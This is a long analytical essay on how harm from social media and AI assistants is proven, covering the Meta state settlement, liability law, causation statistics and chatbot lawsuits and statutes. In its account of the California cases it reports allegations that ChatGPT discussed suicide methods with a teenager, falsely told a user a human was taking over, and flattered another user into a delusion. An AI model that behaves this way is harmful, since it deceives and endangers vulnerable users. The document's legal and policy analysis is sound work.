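During its early expansion, Facebook reached some colleges before others, so Braghieri and colleagues could compare students who had it with students who did not yet have it. They found that symptoms of mental illness increased soon after Facebook arrived on a campus. WellBeing International's *World Happiness Report* (2026), a commentary on the larger report of that name, gives the effect as 0.09 standard deviations, which many researchers would consider trivial.

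Braghieri and colleagues published this result in 2022, about 16 years after the chance to run a proper experiment had passed. Facebook had not chosen the order of the colleges at random, so the researchers had to assume that mental health would otherwise have changed in the same way at early and late campuses. A random order would have removed the need for that assumption at almost no cost to the company. The result also concerns university students using a simple website, so it is poor evidence about 13-year-olds watching short videos on a phone.

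Once nearly everybody has joined social media, researchers are left with worse comparisons. The few teenagers who stay away may have stricter parents or fewer friends. Earlier generations grew up in different economic conditions, and doctors may diagnose depression more readily now. Researchers can ask some users to stop, but those users' friends will still be on it.

In an experiment by Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, American college students wanted an average of $59 to give up TikTok for a month and $47 to give up Instagram. When the offer required most other students on campus to quit too, they were on average willing to pay for it to happen. Someone who quits alone may feel lonely because everyone else is still online. A trial of individual quitters therefore can't measure what would happen if social media disappeared from a whole school, and it may understate the harm social media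 does. It could also overstate the harm, since some isolated teenagers might lose the only company they have if social media disappeared.

Measurement was poor as well. Many studies asked adolescents how long they spent online, which adolescents estimate badly (Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, 2026, *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*). An hour on social media also replaces an hour of something else, so even a real effect might come from lost sleep or exercise. The companies had much better records of use, and they could run experiments that outsiders could not.

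In 2020, Meta ran an experiment called Project Mercury, in which it asked a randomly selected group of users to deactivate Facebook for a week. According to Meta's own summary, they reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Internal documents show that Meta then called off further work and dismissed the findings as "tainted" by the bad publicity around the company. This objection was reasonable, since people who have read that Facebook is harmful may expect to benefit from a break, but a company that wanted an answer would have designed a better study. The public learned of the experiment only in November 2025, through a lawsuit.

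### From unproven harm to unproven safety

In May 2023, the US Surgeon General, the government's leading public spokesman on health, issued an advisory on social media and young people. According to Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski, its main conclusion was that there was not enough evidence to say the platforms were sufficiently safe. The advisory recommended stronger protections and policies to limit children's access further.

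In a much longer report on the same subject, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advises the American government, found that the research did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescents' health across the population. It also cautioned against strict age limits. Both bodies can be right about the evidence, since inconclusive studies prove neither harm nor safety.

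However, when Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski compared these reports with advice from the American Psychological Association, they found that less than 1% of the sources overlapped. The reports also differed in how accurately they cited research and how openly they stated its limits. An official who wants to change the default for a product should therefore say so plainly. If officials instead select the alarming studies, the public may conclude that scientists have proved harm when they have only failed to prove safety.

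A lack of proof of safety cannot by itself justify restricting a new product, because almost all new products lack it. The Surgeon General also had evidence of risk, including studies in which heavy social media use predicted about twice the risk of later depression. But the advisory had no legal force, and companies could keep their products open to teenagers without providing evidence that they were safe.

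### What juries and states did without a consensus

A jury has to decide one person's case even when scientists disagree about social media's effects on the population. On 25 March 2026, after a five-week trial in Los Angeles, jurors found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that it had worsened her mental health. The jury awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's conduct. TikTok and Snap, the owner of Snapchat, had settled before the trial. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that the judge refused both companies a new trial in June and both appealed in July.

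After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media*, an account from Haidt's side of the dispute, reports that the companies had blamed K.G.M. and her parents and argued that the scientific evidence was merely correlational. The verdict does not refute that claim about the science. Jurors concluded that the companies had helped to harm her, but researchers can learn little from that about how often such harm happens. Successful appeals by the companies would not show that social media is safe either.

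Thousands of similar lawsuits followed. *A school district's lawsuit against Meta for mental health costs* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Meta and three other companies settled in May with a rural Kentucky school district that had sought more than $60 million for a 15-year programme to help pupils. About 1,200 districts had similar cases.

In the largest case, dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing Facebook and Instagram to encourage compulsive use by children and of misleading the public about the risks. A trial involving four of the states opened in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories, without admitting wrongdoing. PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026) reports that the judge entered the settlement that same day as a consent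 judgment, a court order whose terms both sides have accepted.

Reports of the settlement's size range from $17 billion to $18 billion. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office (2026) gives a maximum of $17.1 billion, payable over ten years. According to *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay and Chan, 2026), Meta's figure of $18 billion apparently includes a large award to Texas, which had reached a separate agreement. Meta must pay the other states about $12 billion regardless, and roughly $5 billion more only if competitors accept similar restrictions and make comparable payments. Even the maximum comes to about $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

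*Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the main changes. Users under 18 get two hours a day on the apps and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must hide like counts from them, stop notifications during school hours and offer a feed that isn't personalised by an algorithm. If competitors agree to similar terms, the daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block runs from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m.

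The settlement also lets an independent auditor examine Meta's raw data and internal documents. However, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor's recommendations are not binding and that the states will apparently have to keep its reports confidential. Meta says it will give data from consenting users to a new research foundation, according to IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion-dollar settlement*. This could help, but teenagers who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse, and the foundation starts work long after the comparison group disappeared.

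The settlement might accidentally create a new natural experiment, because Florida did not join it. If Meta applies the new limits in Georgia and Alabama but not in Florida, researchers could compare teenagers in Florida with those in the other two states before and after the change. They would need Meta to release the data.

### Objections to the settlement

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, calls the settlement a bad deal for all users. Meta will have to estimate everyone's age, which EFF (2026) argues threatens privacy and anonymity. The settlement limits how often age checks may mistake a minor for an adult, but not how often they may mistake an adult for a minor. On EFF's reading, adults who open an account and decline the check will have to use a teenager's version after two weeks. In effect, users have to prove their age to Meta, although Meta never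 had to prove that its product was safe.

EFF would prefer to give people of all ages tools to set their own limits. Under the settlement, teenagers can relax the restrictions only by linking their account to a parent's, and the parent then sees whom they exchange messages with. Linking accounts may work in a loving family but could endanger a teenager with hostile parents. EFF also objects that Meta must monitor users more closely to enforce the rules, and that the conditional $5 billion gives states a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors.

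*Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (Calvert, 2026) collects other criticisms. Some people consider the payment too small. Others say that the First Amendment would prevent legislators from imposing some of the changes, or that Meta is using a lawsuit to make rules for its competitors, which they call "regulatory capture via litigation". Calvert, a legal scholar at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, calls the settlement "a 10-year experiment", although he also told Scientific American that it was a win for the states, Meta, parents and minors (*Meta to pay $18 billion and make sweeping app changes*, 2026).

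The objection about who makes the rules is the most serious for anyone who hopes lawsuits can replace regulation. A regulator that proposes a two-hour limit usually has to publish its reasons and consider objections. In this settlement, state lawyers and one defendant negotiated the limit, and nobody had to show that two hours is safer than three. But legislators had years to set a limit openly, and Congress still had not passed the Kids Online Safety Act when Meta settled.

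### What carries over to AI assistants

If Haidt and Rausch are right about the harm, millions of adolescents suffered while the evidence accumulated. Their critics think the harm was smaller, in which case a long ban would have deprived many teenagers of something they valued. Either way, releasing social media before studying it meant losing the best chance to find out easily who was right.

AI companies can still avoid part of that loss. More than a billion people already use assistants, so it is too late to hold back the whole product. But a company can release a new feature to a random half of its users, wait several months, and then test people in both groups while they are not using AI. Testing about 1,900 people in each group would give it an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, the size of Facebook's effect on campuses. It would need to recruit more because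 some people would drop out. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that the settlement is a warning to AI developers that they will not have "5-7 years to drag out their kid/teen strategy".

Outsiders will need records of how people use these products. OPB's *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement* (2026) reports that the states accused Instagram's head of promoting a feature that nudged teenagers to take a break but that few of them used. An AI company could similarly advertise a study mode that gives hints instead of answers. The advertisement would mean little if most pupils switched the mode off, and only the company would know whether they had.

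According to EPIC, a privacy organisation, the states relied heavily on Meta's internal studies and messages. Such documents are good evidence of what employees knew or believed, but an employee's comparison of Instagram to a drug does not show that it works like one. The states' reliance on these documents also gives AI companies the same reason not to investigate that Sachs found among chemical makers. A cautious lawyer might advise a company not to find out whether its assistant weakens people's writing unless the law required the research.

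In some ways, AI assistants should be easier to study than social media. Taking an assistant away from one person does not cut her off from her friends, although she may fall behind colleagues who still use one. Researchers can also give her a writing test, which is less easily biased by her expectations than a question about how sad she feels.

The remedies will be harder to transfer. A two-hour limit makes some sense for an app whose critics think people use it too much. It would make little sense for the grant writer, who may lose more skill by having an assistant write a whole application in ten minutes than by arguing with it about her draft all afternoon. She also benefits from the same work that may be weakening her skill, so a regulator can't judge the product by hours of use. And she is an adult, so no parent can adjust her settings, and the Meta settlement gives no new protection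 to users over 18.

AI companies are also in a different legal position from social media companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects online companies from liability for what other people post, so K.G.M.'s lawyers concentrated on design features such as autoplay. An assistant's answers come from the company's own model, which makes it harder for the company to blame somebody else for them. The company can also change those answers for every user overnight. It can therefore correct a harmful design faster than a social network can, but researchers who take 16 years to publish will be describing a product that no longer exists.

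## What must an injured user prove in court?

The grant writer can sue the company behind her assistant without waiting for researchers or regulators, and the court will have to decide her case on whatever evidence exists. But American law places most of the burden of proof on her, and she loses if the evidence on any point she must prove is evenly balanced. In an ordinary product liability claim, she must show that the assistant is a product and that its design was defective or its warnings inadequate. She must also show that assistants can cause the kind of loss she suffered, that this one caused hers, and that the law recognises the loss as an injury.

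An injured user can base her claim on negligence, strict liability or both. For negligence, she must prove that the company was careless, for example because it released a feature without tests that a sensible developer would have run. Strict liability depends on the condition of the product, so a company that took every reasonable precaution is still liable if a defect in its product injured her. She must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

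Negligence also depends on what the company could have foreseen. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports on a lawsuit over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University by a gunman who had used ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned. A company would find it harder to argue that it could not have known users might lose skills, since researchers have warned of this in published trials.

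### Is an assistant a product?

Courts developed strict liability for things like cars and bottled drinks and have been reluctant to extend it to words. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, though it accepted that an aeronautical chart could be one because pilots use it as a technical instrument. An AI assistant can resemble either the encyclopedia or the chart, since it might describe a mushroom or plan a route.

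The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) notes that she rejected a blanket argument against applying product liability to software.

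On this reasoning, failing to check users' ages is a matter of design, and so is a setting that makes an assistant write a whole essay when a pupil asks for help. Sycophancy would again be harder to classify.

The ruling has limited authority. Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and other courts do not have to follow her. She also refused to let the defendants appeal early. In January 2026, Character Technologies and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas on undisclosed terms. The settlements ended the cases before a jury could weigh the evidence or an appeals court could review the ruling.

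OpenAI maintains that ChatGPT is not a product. It is asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss three suits over the university shooting partly on that ground, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether ChatGPT is a product. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) describes an April ruling that let a case against OpenAI continue, but the judge decided only that similar state-court cases were not a reason to dismiss or pause it.

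### Section 230 and free speech

Section 230 protects companies from liability for other people's posts, but it probably does not cover most of an assistant's answers. At a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that it does not protect new content generated by AI, though his remark was not a ruling. A company might still rely on Section 230 when its assistant repeats a web page. That defense would not help against the grant writer, who objects that the assistant did her work for her.

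Free speech is a more serious obstacle. The defendants in *Garcia* argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's words and the public's right to receive them. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech, which left the question open. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man killed in the university shooting is now arguing that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI.

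If higher courts decide that an assistant's answers are protected speech, strict liability will be more open to constitutional challenge than negligence. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court ruled that states may not hold publishers liable for defamation unless they were at fault. A court could apply the same reasoning to an assistant's answers.

### Proving a defect

Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, rely on this test in *Raine v. OpenAI*. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide methods with their son and offered to help him write a note. Few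 jurors would need expert testimony to conclude that parents don't expect a chatbot to do this.

The consumer expectations test works less well for lost skills. In *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. Nobody has much such experience of what happens to a person's writing after years of using an AI assistant.

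Under the risk-utility test, a court decides whether a design's dangers outweigh its benefits, often by comparing it with a safer design the company could have used. The grant writer could propose an assistant that asks for her outline before drafting. Her lawyers could cite the trial by Bastani and colleagues, in which a tool that supported students' own work did less harm than unrestricted GPT-4. The company would answer that its customers want finished drafts and that she was free to write her own outline. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits. This is essentially a risk-utility argument, but in court OpenAI would need evidence of how large the harms and benefits are.

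California has moved part of the burden to manufacturers. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), its supreme court held that once a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The court reasoned that manufacturers have most of the relevant technical evidence. This rule considerably helps plaintiffs suing OpenAI in California, but only after they prove causation, which is the hardest part of a case about gradual cognitive decline.

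A company can also be liable for failing to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about. A notice that an assistant can make mistakes does not tell users that relying on it might weaken their own abilities. The grant writer would usually have to show that a proper warning would have changed what she did. She might struggle to convince a jury that one sentence on a screen would have led her to write her own drafts for two years.

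A company can't always excuse itself by saying it never investigated. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), a federal appeals court held asbestos manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert and said they had a duty to test their products. The ruling makes Wagner's "strategic ignorance" riskier for companies, but a plaintiff may still have to prove what the missing tests would have found.

### The California cases

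*Raine* is now part of Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431, a group of lawsuits coordinated so that one judge can manage the issues they share. *Order Re* (Murphy, 2026), a court order of 3 February, listed the cases for coordination, and *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) puts their number at twelve. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers for four more suits filed in October expect them to join.

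OpenAI denied responsibility in its reply to the Raine family in November 2025. It said that Adam had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had misused the product by getting around its safeguards. The first point is an argument about causation. A company can use a person's history to suggest that the harm would have happened anyway.

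The parents of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also died by suicide, make a particularly specific complaint about design. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025), they allege that ChatGPT displayed a message that it was handing him over to a human when no human was there. If they are right, OpenAI could have removed that message without otherwise changing the assistant.

One of the coordinated cases concerns Allan Brooks's ability to tell what was real. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a separate suit, describes how ChatGPT persuaded him that he had made a historic mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the chat logs found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%.

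Chat logs give these plaintiffs unusually good evidence because they record what the product did in the hours before a death or throughout a delusion. The grant writer's logs would be weaker evidence, because they would show two years of successful applications.

### From "it can cause harm" to "it harmed her"

A plaintiff normally needs expert testimony on general causation, which is whether a product can cause a given kind of harm. A federal judge will exclude that testimony unless the expert more likely than not applied reliable methods properly. A pupil who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot could cite the trial by Bastani and colleagues. The grant writer has no comparable evidence, because no randomised trial has followed working adults for months. A judge might exclude testimony that extrapolates from ten minutes of fractions to two years of professional writing.

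An injured user must prove specific causation, meaning that the product caused her own harm, and she can fail to do so even after the science is settled. Suppose future studies show that heavy use of an assistant multiplies the risk of a serious decline in reasoning by 1.5, a number epidemiologists call the relative risk, or *RR*. If 1% of people would suffer such a decline anyway, there would be 15,000 cases among a million heavy users instead of 10,000. The assistant would have caused 5,000 of them, but nobody could tell which ones.

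The chance that the assistant caused any particular case is therefore 5,000 out of 15,000, or 33%. The general formula is:

chance of causation = (*RR* − 1) / *RR*

A plaintiff with no other evidence must show that this figure is above 50%, which requires a relative risk above 2. At a relative risk of 1.5, all 15,000 people lose, and the company pays nothing to the 5,000 it harmed. Some courts have explicitly looked for a doubling of risk, including the Texas Supreme Court in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), a case about a drug for morning sickness.

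The table applies the formula to the same million users. It assumes that everyone with a serious decline sues and can prove everything except specific causation, for which their only evidence is the relative risk.

| Relative risk | Total cases | Cases the assistant caused | Chance that it caused a given case | People who win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 12,000 | 2,000 | 17% | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15,000 | 5,000 | 33% | 0 |
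| 1.9 | 19,000 | 9,000 | 47% | 0 |
| 2.1 | 21,000 | 11,000 | 52% | 21,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 67% | 30,000 |

Under the rule, companies pay too little when the relative risk is just below 2 and too much when it is just above 2. At 2.1, the company compensates 21,000 people although it harmed 11,000.

The formula is reliable only if the relative risk reflects cause and effect, not a tendency for people who were already struggling to use AI more. The plaintiff must also resemble the people in the study, in how she used the assistant and in her other risks. Finally, the assistant must not protect some users while harming others. Suppose it prevented 2,000 of the 10,000 expected declines and caused 7,000 new ones. There would still be 15,000 cases and a relative risk of 1.5, but the true chance that the assistant caused a given decline would be 7,000 out of 15,000, or 47%.

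The formula also assumes that the assistant did not just speed up a decline that would have happened later anyway. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long warned that the true chance may therefore be higher than the formula gives. A court that treats a relative risk of 2 as a strict threshold may then reject claims from people whom the product probably harmed.

Evidence about the individual can also change the result. If people who mostly request finished drafts have a relative risk of 3, and the grant writer's logs show that she used her assistant this way, the probability that it caused her injury rises to 67%. She could strengthen her case by ruling out illness, poor sleep and other explanations. But only the company is likely to have the usage records researchers would need to calculate a separate risk for people like her.

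Courts could instead award damages in proportion to the chance of causation. If each decline costs $60,000 and the relative risk is 1.5, each of the 15,000 people would receive $20,000. The company would pay $300 million, the cost of the 5,000 declines it caused. This would give it the right incentive, but two-thirds of the money would go to people it had not harmed, and those it had harmed would receive a third of their losses. American courts seldom divide damages this way in personal injury cases.

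Many cognitive harms are also matters of degree. Suppose an assistant lowers every user's score by 3 points on a reasoning test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and doctors diagnose an impairment below 70. The share of users below 70 rises from about 2.3% to 3.6%, a relative risk of about 1.6. The probability that the assistant caused a given user's impairment is then only about 37%, so a diagnosed user would struggle to prove causation even though the assistant lowered everyone's score. If losing 3 points counted as an injury, causation would be easy to prove.

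### Is a lost skill an injury?

American courts have been reluctant to accept claims that a defendant left someone less capable than they should have been. In *Peter W. v. San Francisco Unified School District* (1976), a high school graduate sued because he could read only at about the level of a ten-year-old. A California appeals court rejected the claim because it saw no workable standard for judging teaching and thought too many personal and social influences affect learning to trace the failure to the school.

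Many American courts have followed this approach. Pupils who use AI assistants have the best evidence of causation, but courts may refuse to recognise their loss. They could distinguish their case from Peter W.'s by pointing out that a company can test a product's default setting in a controlled trial, which was impossible for his twelve years of school. English courts have been more open to claims about schooling. In *Phelps v Hillingdon* (2000), the House of Lords accepted that a failure to diagnose a child's dyslexia could support a claim for damages.

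Adults face another difficulty because strict product liability usually compensates physical injury and damage to property other than the product, but not purely financial loss. If the grant writer fails a writing test and misses out on a job, a court may regard her lost salary as purely financial. Severe depression or a psychotic episode is easier to present as an injury because doctors can diagnose it, but some states restrict claims for mental harm without a physical injury.

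### What the states allege

State governments can avoid some of these problems. On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Among other claims, its Attorney General alleges that "users have lost critical thinking skills" and that ChatGPT's design encourages a reliance that is "destroying users' ability to learn".

The state cites the brain-recording experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues but overstates its result, saying that most AI users were "unable to remember a passage they had just written" when they had only failed to quote from it accurately. The state also says that a study by Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft found that excessive use weakens judgement, but the study's title describes it as a survey of self-reported effects. It also cites a Brookings report on children and a study in which students who researched a topic with ChatGPT reasoned less well than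 those who used a search engine. The complaint names many people in connection with suicide and violence, but its paragraphs on thinking do not identify any Floridian whose abilities declined.

Florida uses the alleged cognitive decline in several of its legal claims. It argues that ordinary consumers would not expect ChatGPT to cause "cognitive decline or behavioral addiction in teenagers" and that OpenAI never warned them of this. It pleads both the consumer-expectation and risk-utility tests, but its proposals for a safer design are vague, mostly calling for OpenAI to remove the harmful features and test more thoroughly. The state calls ChatGPT a product in its strict liability claim but elsewhere describes chatbots as providing "an online service". OpenAI may quote that phrase, though software that counts as a service under a privacy law can still be a product under liability law.

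Florida's consumer protection claims avoid the hardest questions about causation because the state can seek penalties without proving that ChatGPT weakened a particular person's reasoning. To prove deception, it has to show that a statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable consumer to their detriment. It can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If OpenAI tells parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers, the state can challenge the basis for that statement. But if a company made no claims about cognitive safety, a deception case would have to depend on what it failed to disclose.

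On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the main accusation is that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. The complaints mention harm to critical thinking, but they focus on violence, suicide, delusions and dangerous medical advice. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that no system can be perfect and that its protections for young people are better than those of many competitors.

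Texas has also sued under its consumer protection laws, as Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports. California followed in November, accusing OpenAI of deceptive safety claims and calling the company a public nuisance, according to KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). Public nuisance law may suit a product that harms 5,000 unidentifiable people because it concerns harm to the community as a whole, but courts disagree about how far it extends to products that people buy and use lawfully. In 2021, the Oklahoma Supreme Court refused to apply it to a company's marketing of opioid painkillers.

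### How Europe is moving the burden

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, changes several parts of the usual claim for products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It imposes strict liability and treats software as a product, even when people use it over the internet. The directive's introductory text says that a major update can count as a new product, so the rules may come to cover an older assistant. The same text excludes information from the definition of a product, which leaves room for a European version of the American argument about design and expression.

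A person who sues must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company does not comply, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

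If the injured person proves a defect and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. The court must also presume a defect, causation or both if she shows that they are likely but faces excessive difficulty in proving them, especially for technical or scientific reasons. The directive's introductory text gives machine learning as an example of complex technology. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

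These rules would help a user who could not otherwise find out how an assistant was designed, but they may not be enough to establish causation. With a relative risk of 1.5, a company could rebut a presumption of causation by showing that two-thirds of such declines would have happened anyway. A court may also decide that a 33% chance that the assistant caused the decline does not make causation "likely". A disclosure order can require a company to compile data it already has, but not to run a trial.

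Companies can also escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless a country has excluded this defence. Placing this burden on the company is an improvement for users, but the defence may succeed for harms that take years to appear, especially if nobody has studied them.

The directive's greatest limitation for cognitive safety is its definition of damage, which covers death, physical injury, "medically recognised damage to psychological health" and some losses of property and data. A delusional disorder or depression could qualify, but becoming worse at writing applications almost certainly would not, unless it was part of a diagnosable condition. The grant writer could therefore get help proving a defect and causation but still have no injury that the directive covers.

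A second European law, the AI Liability Directive, might have helped with claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 but announced in February 2025 that it would abandon it because it saw no prospect of agreement. In some circumstances, courts would have presumed that a company's fault caused an AI system's output, but the injured person would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage. In a case about lost skills, the user can easily show what the assistant wrote but would find it very hard to prove how it affected them, so the directive would not have helped with the harder part of the claim.

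### Strict liability in New Jersey

New Jersey is considering a simpler change, Assembly Bill A5607, which would classify chatbots as consumer products and give their providers a duty to ensure that using them "does not cause injury to a user" (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). Providers could be liable even if they had taken all reasonable care. The bill covers both general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion chatbots, and applies to businesses that make somebody else's chatbot available to the public.

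The bill is based on the People-First Chatbot model bill, which EPIC wrote with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, two other advocacy groups. Legislators introduced it on 5 October 2026. Two weeks later, one committee approved it five to one, with one abstention, and sent it to a second committee, where it remained in mid-November. Users could sue for their actual losses and legal costs, and providers could face penalties of $5,000 for each violation of the bill's specific requirements.

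Supporters argue that strict liability would make companies design safer chatbots. It would also spare users from proving carelessness, which usually requires access to a company's internal documents. Ross Barnes, who runs an AI consulting firm, told Giella that customers who get bad advice do not care whether it came from a person or a model, only who is responsible. The economist Steven Shavell argued more generally in 1980 that a company liable only for negligence has no reason to limit how widely it sells a product once it has taken reasonable care. Under strict liability, it also pays for the remaining harm, so it has to consider whether a feature is worth offering to everyone.

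The main argument against strict liability is that companies would pay for the harm they do but not collect the full value of the help they give. A free assistant earns little from a dyslexic man who needs help writing to his landlord. If one lawsuit could cost more than thousands of such users bring in, the company may refuse to help with anything risky. A small shop that offers a customer service chatbot could also be liable for a model it did not build and cannot inspect.

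Users can also prevent some of the harm, and full compensation might give them less reason to. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. In 2010, Shavell himself and Mitchell Polinsky estimated that legal costs come to about a dollar for every dollar an injured person receives. They concluded that product liability is often hard to justify for widely sold products, because regulation and customers' choices already encourage safety. That argument is weaker for cognitive harm, since American regulators do not require proof of cognitive safety and customers cannot easily notice the harm.

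A second New Jersey bill, A5090, would fine generative AI platforms $20,000 for each failure to prevent certain harmful conduct, but companies could defend themselves by showing that they had made reasonable efforts. This would shift the burden of proof on carelessness to the company without making it pay for harm that reasonable efforts could not prevent. The bill concerns offences such as those against children, so it probably would not cover a gradual loss of skill.

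A5607 would settle whether an assistant is a product, and the grant writer would not have to prove that the company was careless. Under the liability rule Giella describes, she would still have to prove that she was injured and that the assistant caused the injury. For that she would need a study of people who had used an assistant for years, and strict liability would not require the company to conduct one.

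## What do current rules make AI companies show?

On 10 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Adam's Law, named after Adam Raine. From July 2027, a company must assess the risks to children before it offers Californians a new companion chatbot or substantially changes an existing one. No other American law comes closer to requiring the makers of everyday AI assistants to provide evidence of safety. But a company could comply fully without finding out whether a child who uses its assistant can still write an essay alone.

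Most other chatbot rules also concern suicide, sexual content and machines that pass for human. Bernstein observes that most legislation addresses missing safeguards but not addictive design or the loss of social skills.

### California's two laws

California's earlier law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (LegiScan, 2025), dates from October 2025. It bars a company from letting a companion chatbot talk to anyone unless the company has a procedure for keeping the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The company must publish details of the procedure and, from July 2027, report each year how often it referred users to a crisis service. It does not have to show that the procedure works. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

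The law defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes bots that people use only for customer service, productivity or technical help. ChatGPT does much more than that, so the law probably covers it even when the grant writer uses it only for work. A specialised writing tool that did not chat would be exempt, although it might weaken her writing just as much.

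Adam's Law requires more. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a company must summarise its evaluations of each "covered harm" to children, explain its methods and cite the research it consulted. If it used only public benchmarks, meaning standard tests that any developer can run, it must justify not going further. It must also take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. The company therefore bears the burden of production. But it does not have to persuade anyone before release, because no official approves the assessment and the law sets no limit on the risk that may remain.

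The covered harms are foreseeable physical or financial harm, severe psychological or emotional harm, serious invasions of privacy and unlawful discrimination. A boy who never learns to write because a chatbot does his homework may be content, so his loss doesn't fit easily into any of these categories. A lawyer could call his lower future earnings a financial harm, but would struggle to show that the company should have foreseen it.

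Other parts of the law come closer to cognitive safety. Companies must take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from flattering children excessively or encouraging them to rely on it for emotional support. This addresses the kind of sycophancy that Cheng and colleagues studied, but only for children. By default, a child may use a chatbot for one hour at a time and two hours a day, and only a parent can change these limits. The limits, like the two-hour limit in the Meta settlement, will do little to protect writing skills.

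From 2029, companies must also pay for independent audits every two years, though those with revenue below $500 million are exempt until 2032. The auditor examines whether the company has followed the law and how it tested its safeguards. The state's Attorney General receives a summary and can obtain the full report only for cause, while the public sees a "high-level summary". A child who suffers actual harm can sue over missing safeguards but not over a poor risk assessment.

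Adam's Law may leave children in California with less protection for six months. It deletes the earlier rules for users a company knows are minors, including a required reminder every three hours to take a break. California laws normally take effect on 1 January, but most of the replacement rules don't start until 1 July 2027.

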